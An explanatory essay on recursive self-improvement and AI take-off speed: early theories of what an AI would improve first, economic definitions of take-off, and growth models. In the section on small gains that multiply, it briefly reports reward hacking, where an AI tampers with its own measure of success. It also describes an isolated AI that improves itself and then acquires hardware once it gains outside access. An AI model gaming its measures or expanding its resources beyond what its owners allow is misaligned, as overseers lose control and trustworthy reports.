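# Recursive Self-Improvement and Take-off Speed: What an AI Might Improve First and Why the Order Matters

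## Self-improvement and take-off speed: the basic ideas

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to improve AI, with or without humans, and the improved AI is then better at making further improvements. Take-off speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. The two ideas are linked because AI might do AI research. If a better system does better research, that research produces a still better system, and the loop can continue as long as each round contributes enough to the next. Computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, economists have disagreed since the 1960s about how far such a loop would go.

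### Good's argument

The best-known argument that self-improvement would go very far comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later authors date to either 1965 or 1966, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

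Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a step he left implicit. A machine that designs one better machine has produced one improvement, and an explosion requires each new machine to design a better one in turn. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this step explicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a first system that creates a second, which creates a third, each more capable at AI research than the last.

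The gains also have to hold up from one generation to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers argued by induction that if a system can build a slightly more capable successor, enough generations lead to superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that Chalmers made this depend on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. If each generation is 10% more capable than its parent, capability grows almost elevenfold after 25 generations. If instead the gain halves every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%, however many generations follow. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues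 (2026) raise this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that his conclusion may fail if new ideas become harder to find, or if some input that grows slowly holds back the rest (a bottleneck).

The speed of take-off also depends on how long each turn of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Twenty-five generations take more than twelve years at six months each, but less than six months at a week each. Ord argues that models of runaway growth have neglected generation time.

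Good's definition also assumes that the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity from the outset, so no stage of its design work has to wait for a human. Real AI systems are uneven, and one may write code well but choose experiments badly. Good's definition rules out this unevenness, so the question of which ability improves first does not arise.

### Four processes under one name

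Writers use "self-improvement" for several different processes, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence of another.

Some computer viruses alter their own code to escape detection. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, classes this as mere self-modification, because the programs don't get any better. Other programs do improve themselves for a while. His example is a program that makes source code run faster. Running it on its own code might yield a 20% gain on the first pass, 3% on the second (the figures are his guesses), and nothing after a few more.

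A model can help build its successor without changing itself. Ord notes that AI has already found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems. These advances improve a line of systems, so the word "self" fits only loosely. Yampolskiy suggests replacing it with "source-code" to avoid having to define the self.

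In a laboratory where people and AI share the work, people carry out part of the improvement loop. Yampolskiy calls this indirect improvement and hesitates to count it as self-improvement, because the scientists themselves don't change. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, an early attempt at a theory of self-improving AI, separated four stages by how much the AI contributes. In the first, the AI adds nothing noticeable to what a programmer can do with ordinary tools. In the second, it improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project. In the third, it does a significant portion of the work, though progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it.

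A feedback loop can exist at any of these stages and still be negligible. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The search engine is far from what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

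Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case where AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress while every outside input, such as human labour or the stock of computing hardware, stays constant. They separate it from "R&D automatability", the point at which AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A laboratory could fully automate its research and still see progress slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder. Under their definition, it could also have self-sustaining acceleration while people still did some of the research, as long as the number of people did not have to grow. They roughly calculate that today's feedback loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

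Some authors reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses the term more broadly, for everything from AI that helps people a little to AI that does all the work, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. The broader usage is better for questions about order, because many of the improvements that might come first would come while people still do much of the research.

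### Getting better, and getting better at getting better

A chess program can get stronger with each game without getting better at improving, because the procedure that turns games into skill stays the same. Yudkowsky built his theory around this difference between improving at a task and improving at improvement itself. In a weakly self-improving process, an outside improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a pool of content whose items help improve one another. His examples are human evolution, in which natural selection worked on a growing pool of genes, and human culture, in which brains that have hardly changed work on a growing pool of knowledge. Both processes accelerated, but the improver did not become more intelligent in either.

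In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also change the system making the improvements. For example, when an AI finds a better way to train its successor, the successor that results will look for the next improvement. Yudkowsky knew of no example in nature, so he cautioned against using the steady exponential growth of human knowledge as a guide. That growth came from a powerful and constant intelligence, while a self-improving AI would start with a feeble intelligence that changes along the way. Growth might be slower than exponential early on and faster later. An AI that has improved a few of its components might manage to improve them a second time but never a third. He expected programmers to dominate the early period entirely.

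Despite its name, strong self-improvement is therefore compatible with slow progress. Yampolskiy uses "weak" and "strong" differently. He defines weak self-improvement as ordinary tuning and strong self-improvement as a kind that in theory has no diminishing returns. This settles the main dispute, over whether returns diminish, by definition. He also usefully restricts what counts as recursive improvement. A system that invents a faster type of memory may qualify, but one that just buys more memory does not.

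What counts as part of the improver is not always obvious. For example, a model might never change but keep a growing file of notes and tools for its own use. If the improver is the model alone, this resembles culture and counts as weak. If the improver includes the file, and the file makes the two together better at extending it, the process looks strong. Yudkowsky's treatment of culture suggests the first reading, but for predicting the pace of progress, how much the file helps matters more than the label.

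### Two clocks for a take-off

Bostrom classified take-offs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to judge take-off speed from economic statistics. As AI Impacts, a research group, quotes it, take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against about 3% now, so even a slow take-off would be an upheaval. One critic argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people hearing "slow" may confuse how smooth the change is with how soon it comes, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

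Bostrom times a change in machines and Christiano times a change in the economy, so they can classify the same history differently. For example, AI might take three years to go from human level to superintelligence, while price, regulation or habit keeps almost every firm from using it until the end. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate. If world output then doubles within a year, without an earlier doubling over four years, Christiano would call it fast. An online post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, describes a similar history, in which AI advances gradually but remains too small a part of the economy to show up in total output until late. Conversely, modest AI systems might double world output over four years before one system passes from human level to superintelligence in two days. Bostrom would call that takeoff fast, and Christiano would call it slow.

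A reply to that post shows where the economic boundary between slow and fast take-off lies. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output, and the total goes from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from about an eightieth of a unit to one unit. That takes the total from just over one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a doubling, so the take-off is narrowly slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the take-off is fast, because the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output and no four-year doubling has come first. Neither calculation shows how long a system spent between human level and superintelligence.

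Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His model's median prediction is three years. Because the measure concerns what AI could do, delays in adoption do not directly lengthen this period.

### What there is to change, and in what order

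A present AI system has several parts that people, or an AI, could change. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model responds to input. Training adjusts them automatically. The training method includes the structure of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the tasks and rewards. By one measure in Cunningham and colleagues, better methods reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Data is what the model learns from, which can be text that people wrote, problems with answers that a program can check, or a record of the model's own attempts.

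The harness is the program around the trained model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory files and control code. An engineer can change all of this without retraining the model, and the change takes effect the next time the system runs. Improvements to chips take the longest to have an effect, because a better design has to be manufactured and installed before anyone can use it. Laboratories need chips to train models, run experiments, and run the finished models that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues treat these three uses separately because any of them could become the bottleneck.

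A change to one part can also multiply AI labour without making any system more intelligent. If a laboratory halves the computing power that each copy of a model needs, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Ord calls runaway growth of this sort an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, and thinks researchers have yet to model an explosion in intelligence itself.

An AI that does AI research, or the people who direct it, can choose what to improve first. One option is the harness. Others are running efficiency, the useful output per unit of compute when a trained model is in use, and training efficiency, which means reaching a given level of ability with less compute. The AI could also work on sample efficiency, so that a system learns a skill from less data or experience, or on memory, if retaining what a system learned on one task helps it do better on the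 next. It could improve self-analysis, the ability to find out how it works and where it fails, or research judgement, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The order matters because a gain in one of these areas can speed up work on the others or have no effect on it. Greater running efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI researchers at once, but they add little if every experiment still has to wait for chips, or if neither they nor the staff can tell which experiments to run.

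## Early theories of what an AI would improve first

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 and published as a book chapter in 2007, ends with one of the first detailed proposals about the order in which an AI would make improvements. The proposal concerns a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. Nobody had built such a program, so Yudkowsky reasoned from a theory of how the parts of a mind depend on one another.

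### From expertise down to the machinery

In this theory, the bottom layer of a mind consists of computational subsystems, such as those that form memories or interpret images. Together, the subsystems produce cognitive talents, such as the ability to form useful concepts. These talents combine with acquired expertise, which is what the mind has learned about a field, to produce competence in a domain such as programming.

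An AI that becomes competent at programming can use that skill to improve the layers beneath it. Expertise is the easiest to improve. The AI might try several ways of speeding up a routine and remember which one worked, which is ordinary learning. Improving a talent is harder, because the AI has to think deliberately about something that happens automatically in people. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that reasons about how to form and store its own categories. Rewriting the subsystems is the hardest. He argued that each step takes more intelligence than the one before, because a weak AI can understand only small parts of any complicated system, including itself. At first it would have to work on small components, using simple measures of success that its programmers supply.

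In a current AI system, expertise corresponds loosely to the notes and tools in the harness, and subsystems correspond loosely to the network and its training method.

Yudkowsky also thought that the deepest changes were the most powerful. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, he wrote, "The further down you reach, the more power" (Yudkowsky, 2006). People can learn better habits of thought, but no habit of thought can make their neurons fire 200 million times a second instead of 200. If he was right that deeper changes are both harder and more powerful, an AI starts with the weakest kind of improvement. It gets to the strong kind only if the weak improvements, or its programmers, make it intelligent enough.

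A gain also spreads further if the AI has already reworked more of itself, because when it gets smarter it can go back and improve those parts again. An AI that has reworked only two or three small routines has little to revisit.

### Running out of improvements

An AI may run out of improvements it can find, whatever layer it works on. Yudkowsky distinguished four epochs of self-improvement by how soon this happens. In the first, the AI applies a fixed set of routines everywhere and then stops. An optimizing compiler, like the code-speeding program in Yampolskiy's example, may make thousands of changes, but the program's design stays the same.

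In the second epoch, the AI searches for improvements much as a chess program searches through moves. More computing power sometimes finds another improvement, but linear gains require exponentially more of it, and the AI can find only limited kinds of improvement. By the third epoch, the AI understands programming well enough that it can always see many possible improvements, though perhaps minor ones. Its programmers usually upgrade it before it finishes them, and only their upgrades let it see new kinds of improvement. In the fourth epoch, some of the AI's own changes make it smart enough to see possibilities it could not see before.

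Yudkowsky described the next stage, open-ended self-improvement, but left it off his list, remarking that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo. In this stage, by the time the AI has made every improvement it can find at one level, it has become capable enough to find the next set without help from programmers.

Yudkowsky gave a matching scale for how well an AI understands code. At the lowest level, it can change code only in ways that leave the algorithm unchanged. At the next, it understands what code is for and recognises what two implementations of the same data structure have in common. He thought this was beyond any AI of 2002. At the third level, it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, with the algorithm responsible, and so invent and test new algorithms. At the highest, it understands how the parts of a mind add up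 to intelligence and can add a new process of its own. The optimisation algorithms that Ord credits to AI suggest that some systems can now invent and test algorithms. Yudkowsky warned that an AI with this ability will not necessarily invent better algorithms than its programmers, since that depends on their relative skill and how much effort each makes.

The best-known early program that worked on its own methods was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s after AM, his program for finding interesting mathematical concepts. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb. It chose a topic, then a promising task within the topic, then a heuristic to apply. Lenat wrote the heuristics in a form that the program could take apart and change, so heuristics could modify other heuristics, including the ones that made the changes. For example, the program started with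 a rule to investigate extreme cases and arrived at a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. Lenat reported that most of the conceptual work was finding a notation in which rules could alter one another without breaking.

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, an online proposal to rebuild the program, repeats reports that EURISKO became champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. The post also complains that Lenat never released the source code despite requests, which made the results hard to check. Yudkowsky called the results of AM and EURISKO significant but controversial, and possibly a little exaggerated.

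EURISKO fits Yudkowsky's second epoch best, since it could search among its rules but eventually stopped finding improvements. One reason such programs stall, according to Hall (2007) in *Self-improving AI*, is that every structure a program builds gives it more to combine, so the space it has to search keeps growing. Hall sees the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection.

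Lenat concluded that programs like EURISKO knew too little, and he moved on to Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. In 2002 Yudkowsky complained that the field had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis when it could have reused the design, for example to tune the settings of other programs. By 2008 he was arguing that EURISKO had lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, cite EURISKO as a case of self-improvement in a system without general intelligence, and they think an AI with a narrow talent for writing code could start in the same way. EURISKO supports their view that self-improvement can start in a narrow system, but it is poor evidence that such a start leads far, because it stopped improving while it was still narrow.

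### How much intelligence the loop needs

After decades of such failures, some AI researchers began calling the idea of unlimited machine self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepted that the label fitted many specific learning machines and asked whether it fitted every possible one. He used "universality" to mean a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

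Hall noted, as evidence against universality, that every known animal has a limit to what it can learn. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it, and people learn rapidly in childhood and then level off. A learner also needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, and those assumptions restrict what it can learn. His evidence for universality was evolution, which faced the same growing search space as AM and by that reasoning should have stalled at single-celled life. Some unknown mechanism must have kept the search manageable as organisms grew more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it.

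Hall found an argument based on the example of the scientific community most persuasive. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may stay attached to a mistaken theory. A community can try many starting assumptions and keep the ones that fit the world, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. Anyone who can build a human-level AI can build a community of them, so he concluded that universality is possible.

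This argument is weaker than Hall suggests. Science has kept growing partly because the number of scientists and their funding have grown too. Cunningham and colleagues' objection to Good, that new ideas may become harder to find, also applies here, so a community might learn more and more slowly even if its knowledge has no ceiling.

Hall set a high threshold for the self-improvement loop. He guessed that the average person falls just below universality, and that the loop needs AIs at the level of research scientists, whose IQ he put at about 140, roughly the top 1% of people. He conceded that IQ only correlates with the ability to innovate. He thought the loop also needs many such AIs, since one working alone might get stuck in its own assumptions. He therefore expected any take-off to be slower than others had imagined.

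He also argued that speed is no substitute for ability. If computing kept getting cheaper at the historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast for the same money. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. Yet Hall suspected that a fast AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while a fast AI with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest instead that on many practical tasks, though not all, a weaker intelligence can match a stronger one by taking more steps and more time. If this is true of research, making an AI cheaper to run is a good first improvement, but if Hall is right, it helps little until the AI is good enough to do research.

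Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say where the threshold lay. He compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes, in which a small improvement can have a very large effect by triggering a chain of others. Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to another that is 80% as large. The whole chain then adds up to five times the first gain. At 90% it adds up to ten times, and at 100% it has no limit. A modest change in this percentage can therefore matter more than the size of any single improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew how improvements would trigger one another, and that progress after the threshold could happen at any speed.

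He was more confident that AI would not stay near human level for long. People are just the first species capable of rapid cultural growth, and he saw no reason for a limit on minds in general to fall at exactly that point. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling at human level, but a weaker one that AI would pass through the human range quickly, because progress could be slow even without a ceiling if the work gets harder.

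By 2006 he no longer called the growth of human culture exponential, only accelerating. He had stopped calling intelligence "complex" unless he could say how, because the word explained nothing. Instead of stating that a seed AI is strongly self-improving, he claimed that people could probably build some minds that are. He also doubted that human evolution had accelerated at all on the way to some critical threshold. If human ancestors crossed a threshold without speeding up first, the pace of progress before a threshold gives little warning of what comes after it.

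Yudkowsky made these changes in answer to Eric Baum, an AI researcher who saw no real difference between strong and weak self-improvement. Baum suggested that the top level of a mind may be a simple, fixed module that picks the best of several options, so that all the progress happens in the levels below. He argued that language and culture had already improved human thought in this way. Yudkowsky replied that it matters little which level the progress happens in, as long as the whole mind can apply itself to its own improvement.

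Baum also argued that finding the software of intelligence is NP-hard, which means that every known method takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. Yudkowsky answered that evolution would then have needed exponentially more generations for each equal step in intelligence, and the history of human ancestors shows no such pattern. He allowed that the best possible intelligence may well be that hard to find, but he thought an AI could reach that limit only after far surpassing human ability. His evidence covers only the range that evolution has already searched, so how far an AI could get before reaching the limit is a guess.

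Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a November 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where he asked why human brains had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzee brains. He guessed that the ability to model other animals' minds had improved the ability to model one's own, which supported recursive thought, which made language possible, and so on. A wiki summary, reprinted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, defines the three terms. In a cascade, one development makes others possible. In a cycle, completing a process causes more of the same process. An insight is a piece of information that makes many other problems easier to solve.

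These distinctions make the order proposed in 2002 less fixed. In a cascade, each improvement depends on what the last one made possible, so an observer may be unable to name the next one in advance. Turchin and Denkenberger draw that conclusion, and describe a cascade as a process that always takes the step with the largest expected gain. A cycle is easier to forecast, because an observer can measure how much each round adds. An insight might come at any point and move an AI several steps at once.

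### Whether programming comes early

Yudkowsky expected AI to become good at programming before most other things. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place each dot of colour by reasoning, because people evolved senses for objects and sounds but none for code. An AI could have a sense for code, which might let it perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive the shape of a chair, at every level from simple teaching languages down to the machine code of its own hardware. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with this sense might program better than people while still falling short of them in general.

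An AI could also gain an advantage through sheer effort. People can still write better short stretches of machine code than compilers can, but compilers have taken over most of that work because they are fast and don't get bored. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently advanced AI could apply the same sustained effort to higher levels of design.

Hall expected the opposite order. Automatic programming was one of the least developed branches of AI in 2007, and he wrote that "early human-level AIs will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers." Yudkowsky's order has held up better, since AI already helps write the code of new AI systems, as Ord notes. His reason for it has not clearly held up, because present language models learned to program mainly by training on large amounts of text and code, without being given a separate sense for it. AI's success at programming also does not refute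 Hall's deeper claim that the loop requires originality, since an AI may program well without being original.

A sense for code is one of several advantages that an AI might have over people from the start. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who studies the prospects of advanced AI, surveyed these advantages, including greater speed and memory, the ability to copy oneself, and access to one's own workings. Yudkowsky's earlier list overlaps with his. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip in 2002 could carry out billions of steps in that time. Relative to body size, the front part of the brain grew roughly sixfold in human ancestors over five million years. At the pace of the early 2000s, computing power per dollar grew sixfold in 3.9 years. Yudkowsky also thought that several AIs could merge into one large mind, and he noted that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

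Some of these advantages do not depend on the AI's intelligence. Its owners can give it speed, memory and extra copies by buying hardware. Access to its own workings, however, is useful only if the AI can understand them. Speed and copying could therefore come very early, and changes based on self-understanding much later, which agrees with Yudkowsky's order for the inner layers of a mind. He also cautioned that the strengths of ordinary programs, such as their immunity to distraction, might not carry over to an AI that runs on the same machines.

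### Small gains that multiply

Yudkowsky and Hall both looked for a threshold beyond which improvement becomes self-sustaining. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI could far surpass people without such a threshold. They divide an AI into levels, from hardware through learning and code to goals, and add outside resources and the number of cooperating AIs. Counting sublevels, they find about thirty places for improvement.

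They expect returns at each level to diminish quickly. In computer chess, their example, the depth a program can search grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions it examines. Spreading the search over more processors adds a further loss, and extra depth adds less and less to playing strength. They estimate that strength grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of processors, so it almost stops growing. Yet when researchers increased both the number of processors and the speed of each, the combined gain was the product of the two separate gains.

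Turchin and Denkenberger extend this finding to all thirty sublevels. If each yields only a twofold gain, the combined gain is 2^30, just over a billion. They call this estimate conservative because it leaves out any gain from recursion, and they equate the result with a billion people.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If each sublevel brings a gain of 50%, the total falls to about 190,000, and at 10% it is only 17. If ten of the thirty sublevels each double the total and the rest add nothing, it is about a thousand. The levels they discuss also include reward hacking, in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success, though they treat this as a malfunction. Above all, the evidence that gains multiply comes from two closely related properties of chess hardware. Better data and a better learning method may be two ways of fixing the same weakness, in which case the second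 would add little once the first is in place.

The online question *What is being improved in recursive self improvement?* divides software performance into the efficiency of the algorithms, their fit to the hardware, the speed of a single processor, and the use of many processors at once. Engineers have worked hard on all four, which the post gives as a reason to doubt that many large gains remain for an AI to find quickly. This objection applies best to speed. It doesn't address how much an AI could gain by learning more from the same experience or by choosing better problems.

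Turchin and Denkenberger guess that the largest gains would come from learning and hardware. They put the gain from optimising and debugging code at a factor of 2 and from new subprograms at a factor of 10, but think learning could yield factors in the millions. They cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games after some hours of play against itself, without redesigning itself. They distinguish between learning from large amounts of data, where each item changes an AI's abilities little, and learning rare lessons with large effects, such as a better rule for making rules.

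Turchin and Denkenberger's order depends on the AI's situation as well as its ability. An AI that its owners keep isolated cannot buy chips or read the whole internet, and may be unable to write to the part of memory that holds its code. It can still work out better rules for its own thinking, as EURISKO did. Such rules need less testing than new code and are less likely to cause a crash. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that learning and better rules could make such an AI 10 to 1,000 times as capable. The AI adds hardware once it has outside access, and develops new kinds of electronic components only when it can outdo human industry.

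### Where the proposals agree, and how to test them

Yudkowsky's order starts in much the same place as Turchin and Denkenberger's, with learning and small changes to code. Both orders put a redesign of the AI's core late because it takes more intelligence, and Turchin and Denkenberger add that it is riskier. Hall ranks kinds of AI instead of parts of a single AI, but he also puts self-sustaining improvement late, after a long period in which AI is useful in more ordinary ways.

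Early theorists disagreed about what an AI would need before recursive self-improvement could begin. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was the practical route, though evolution had shown that it was not strictly necessary. Hall thought the process would require something close to a research institute of AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger thought skill at writing code might be enough to start, and that an AI could become superintelligent even without recursive self-improvement.

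Researchers can test several of these claims on present systems. They could check Yudkowsky's order by letting models of different strength change their own notes, tools and training methods. If he is right, weak models should gain from better notes but fail to improve their training, and stronger models should do both. Researchers could find out which epoch a system has reached by letting it improve itself until it stops making progress, then checking whether its changes have made new kinds of improvement possible or whether it needs a better model from its developers.

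The claim that gains multiply is easy to check for any pair of improvements. If each doubles performance by itself, the two together should quadruple it, and anything less means that they overlap. A test of Hall's view would compare a single AI with a group of AIs that start from different assumptions and together have the same computing power as the single one.

Experiments of this kind cannot settle whether universality exists. If a system stalls, it may only have started below the threshold, as Hall says of EURISKO and its relatives. Even after a hundred successful improvements, a system may still stop improving at the next attempt.

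## How one improvement speeds up the next

In this invented example, a laboratory has three jobs and can work on only one at a time. Job A takes 12 months at the laboratory's present speed and doubles the speed of all later research. Job B takes 3 months and multiplies research speed by 1.2. Job C takes 12 months and leaves research speed unchanged, but the laboratory wants the result for other reasons.

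If the laboratory starts with B, it finishes that job after 3 months. A then takes 10 months instead of 12, because research now goes 1.2 times as fast. With both gains in place, the laboratory works at 2.4 times its original speed, so C takes 5 months, and the whole list takes 18 months. In the order C, A, B, the first two jobs take 12 months each, because nothing has sped them up, and B takes 1.5 months, for a total of 25.5 months. The laboratory does the same work and ends at the same speed in both cases, but the second order takes 7.5 months longer.

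### A rule for the order

The best order follows from comparing two neighbouring jobs. Suppose job 1 takes w₁ months of work and multiplies research speed by m₁, while job 2 takes w₂ months and multiplies it by m₂. At the starting speed, the pair takes w₁ + w₂/m₁ months if job 1 goes first, and w₂ + w₁/m₂ months if job 2 does. Swapping them makes no difference to any other job on the list, because research is m₁ × m₂ times as fast after both of them in either order. Job 1 should therefore go first if w₁ + w₂/m₁ is the smaller sum, which rearranges to:

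(1 − 1/m₁)/w₁ > (1 − 1/m₂)/w₂

So the laboratory should calculate (1 − 1/m)/w for each job and start with the job that scores highest. The term 1 − 1/m is the share of time a job saves on everything after it, which is a half if the job doubles speed and a sixth if it multiplies speed by 1.2. Dividing by w gives the saving per month of work. B scores 0.056, A 0.042 and C 0.

This rule favours modest gains that take little work, because no speed-up can save more than all of the remaining time. A tenfold speed-up saves 90% of it, which is less than twice the 50% that a doubling saves. If the tenfold speed-up takes 12 months of work, it scores 0.075 (0.9 ÷ 12). A two-month job that makes research only 1.2 times as fast scores 0.083 (0.167 ÷ 2), so it should come first.

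The rule minimises the time to finish the whole list. A laboratory that only wants to double its speed as soon as possible should start with A, which takes 12 months, because B followed by A takes 13. The rule also assumes that a gain speeds up every later job equally. Models with several kinds of task drop this assumption.

Jobs may also depend on one another. Suppose A is a new training method and C is a set of tests needed to tell whether the method works. C speeds up nothing by itself, but it now has to come before A, the most powerful improvement on the list. The laboratory should therefore score the two as a single job that takes 24 months of work and doubles research speed. The pair scores 0.021, which is still below B, so the best order is B, C, A, which takes 23 months.

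If B instead requires C, the two together take 15 months of work and make research only 1.2 times as fast. Their combined score is 0.011, so A should go first, and B falls from first place to last. An improvement that looks quick may be a poor place to start if it needs long preparation.

### Effort divided by difficulty

A laboratory rarely knows in advance how much each job will help, so theorists have mostly tried to describe the overall pace of improvement. Bostrom proposes that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, adjusted for their skill. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Job A raises the optimization power available for everything after it.

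Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, because a project could buy more hardware and an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb what people have written. He found the recalcitrance of algorithms harder to judge, but thought it could be very low if only one last insight were missing. He concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely, because optimization power would rise as the AI took over the work of improving itself.

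The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance does not guarantee acceleration. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman models the case where the AI supplies all the effort, so optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the extra effort and extra difficulty cancel out, and intelligence grows linearly.

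Katja Grace, who wrote the guide *Superintelligence 6*, did not think Bostrom's argument held. Its most controversial step, in her view, is that it needs either explosive growth before crossover or a crossover that is already close. She also looked for evidence that more effort reliably brings faster progress. Funding for renewable energy research in rich countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, but she found surprisingly little sign of this in measures of the technology's progress. A comment under the guide objects that if hardware and reading are such easy sources of improvement, developers will already have used them on the way to human level. Language models support this objection, since they read enormous amounts of text long before they can do research.

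Hoffman also considers an AI that can either improve its own software or earn money to buy hardware. In his model, intelligence depends on both, and the AI does best by working on them at the same time. If a 1% improvement in software adds twice as much to intelligence as a 1% increase in hardware, the AI should put two-thirds of its effort into software. This share is the same whatever hardware costs, as long as the price stays fixed or falls steadily. The three jobs differ because each is finished once and brings its whole gain at the end. When improvements are open-ended and support each other, how to divide the effort matters more than which comes first.

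### The growth law

Economists have a more precise version of the same contest between effort and difficulty. It comes from a 1995 model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord and Cunningham and colleagues both apply to AI. In Ord's account, A stands for how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and L for the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which A increases, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating one another's work and having to coordinate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it multiplies the speed by only 1.41. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes the same researchers twice as long as the one before.

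Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers then rises in step with efficiency, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation, and collecting everything constant into k, gives:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A adds labour, which makes research 2^λ times as fast, but it also makes further progress harder, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

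The table shows what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months.

| r | Change from one doubling to the next | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | none | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. At r = 1.2 this takes just under three years, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite before the end of the fourth year. At r = 0.8 the ten doublings take ten years. Estimates of r are uncertain enough that this difference matters a great deal.

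The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, an r of 1.2 shortens each doubling by only 7%. The top row also requires λ to be 1.2, so twice as many researchers must make more than twice as much progress. Ord's account rules this out by limiting λ to at most 1. However, Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, thought machines might achieve this (*The time scale of artificial intelligence*, 1985). Human scientists can share their ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could quickly access everything in one another. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive.

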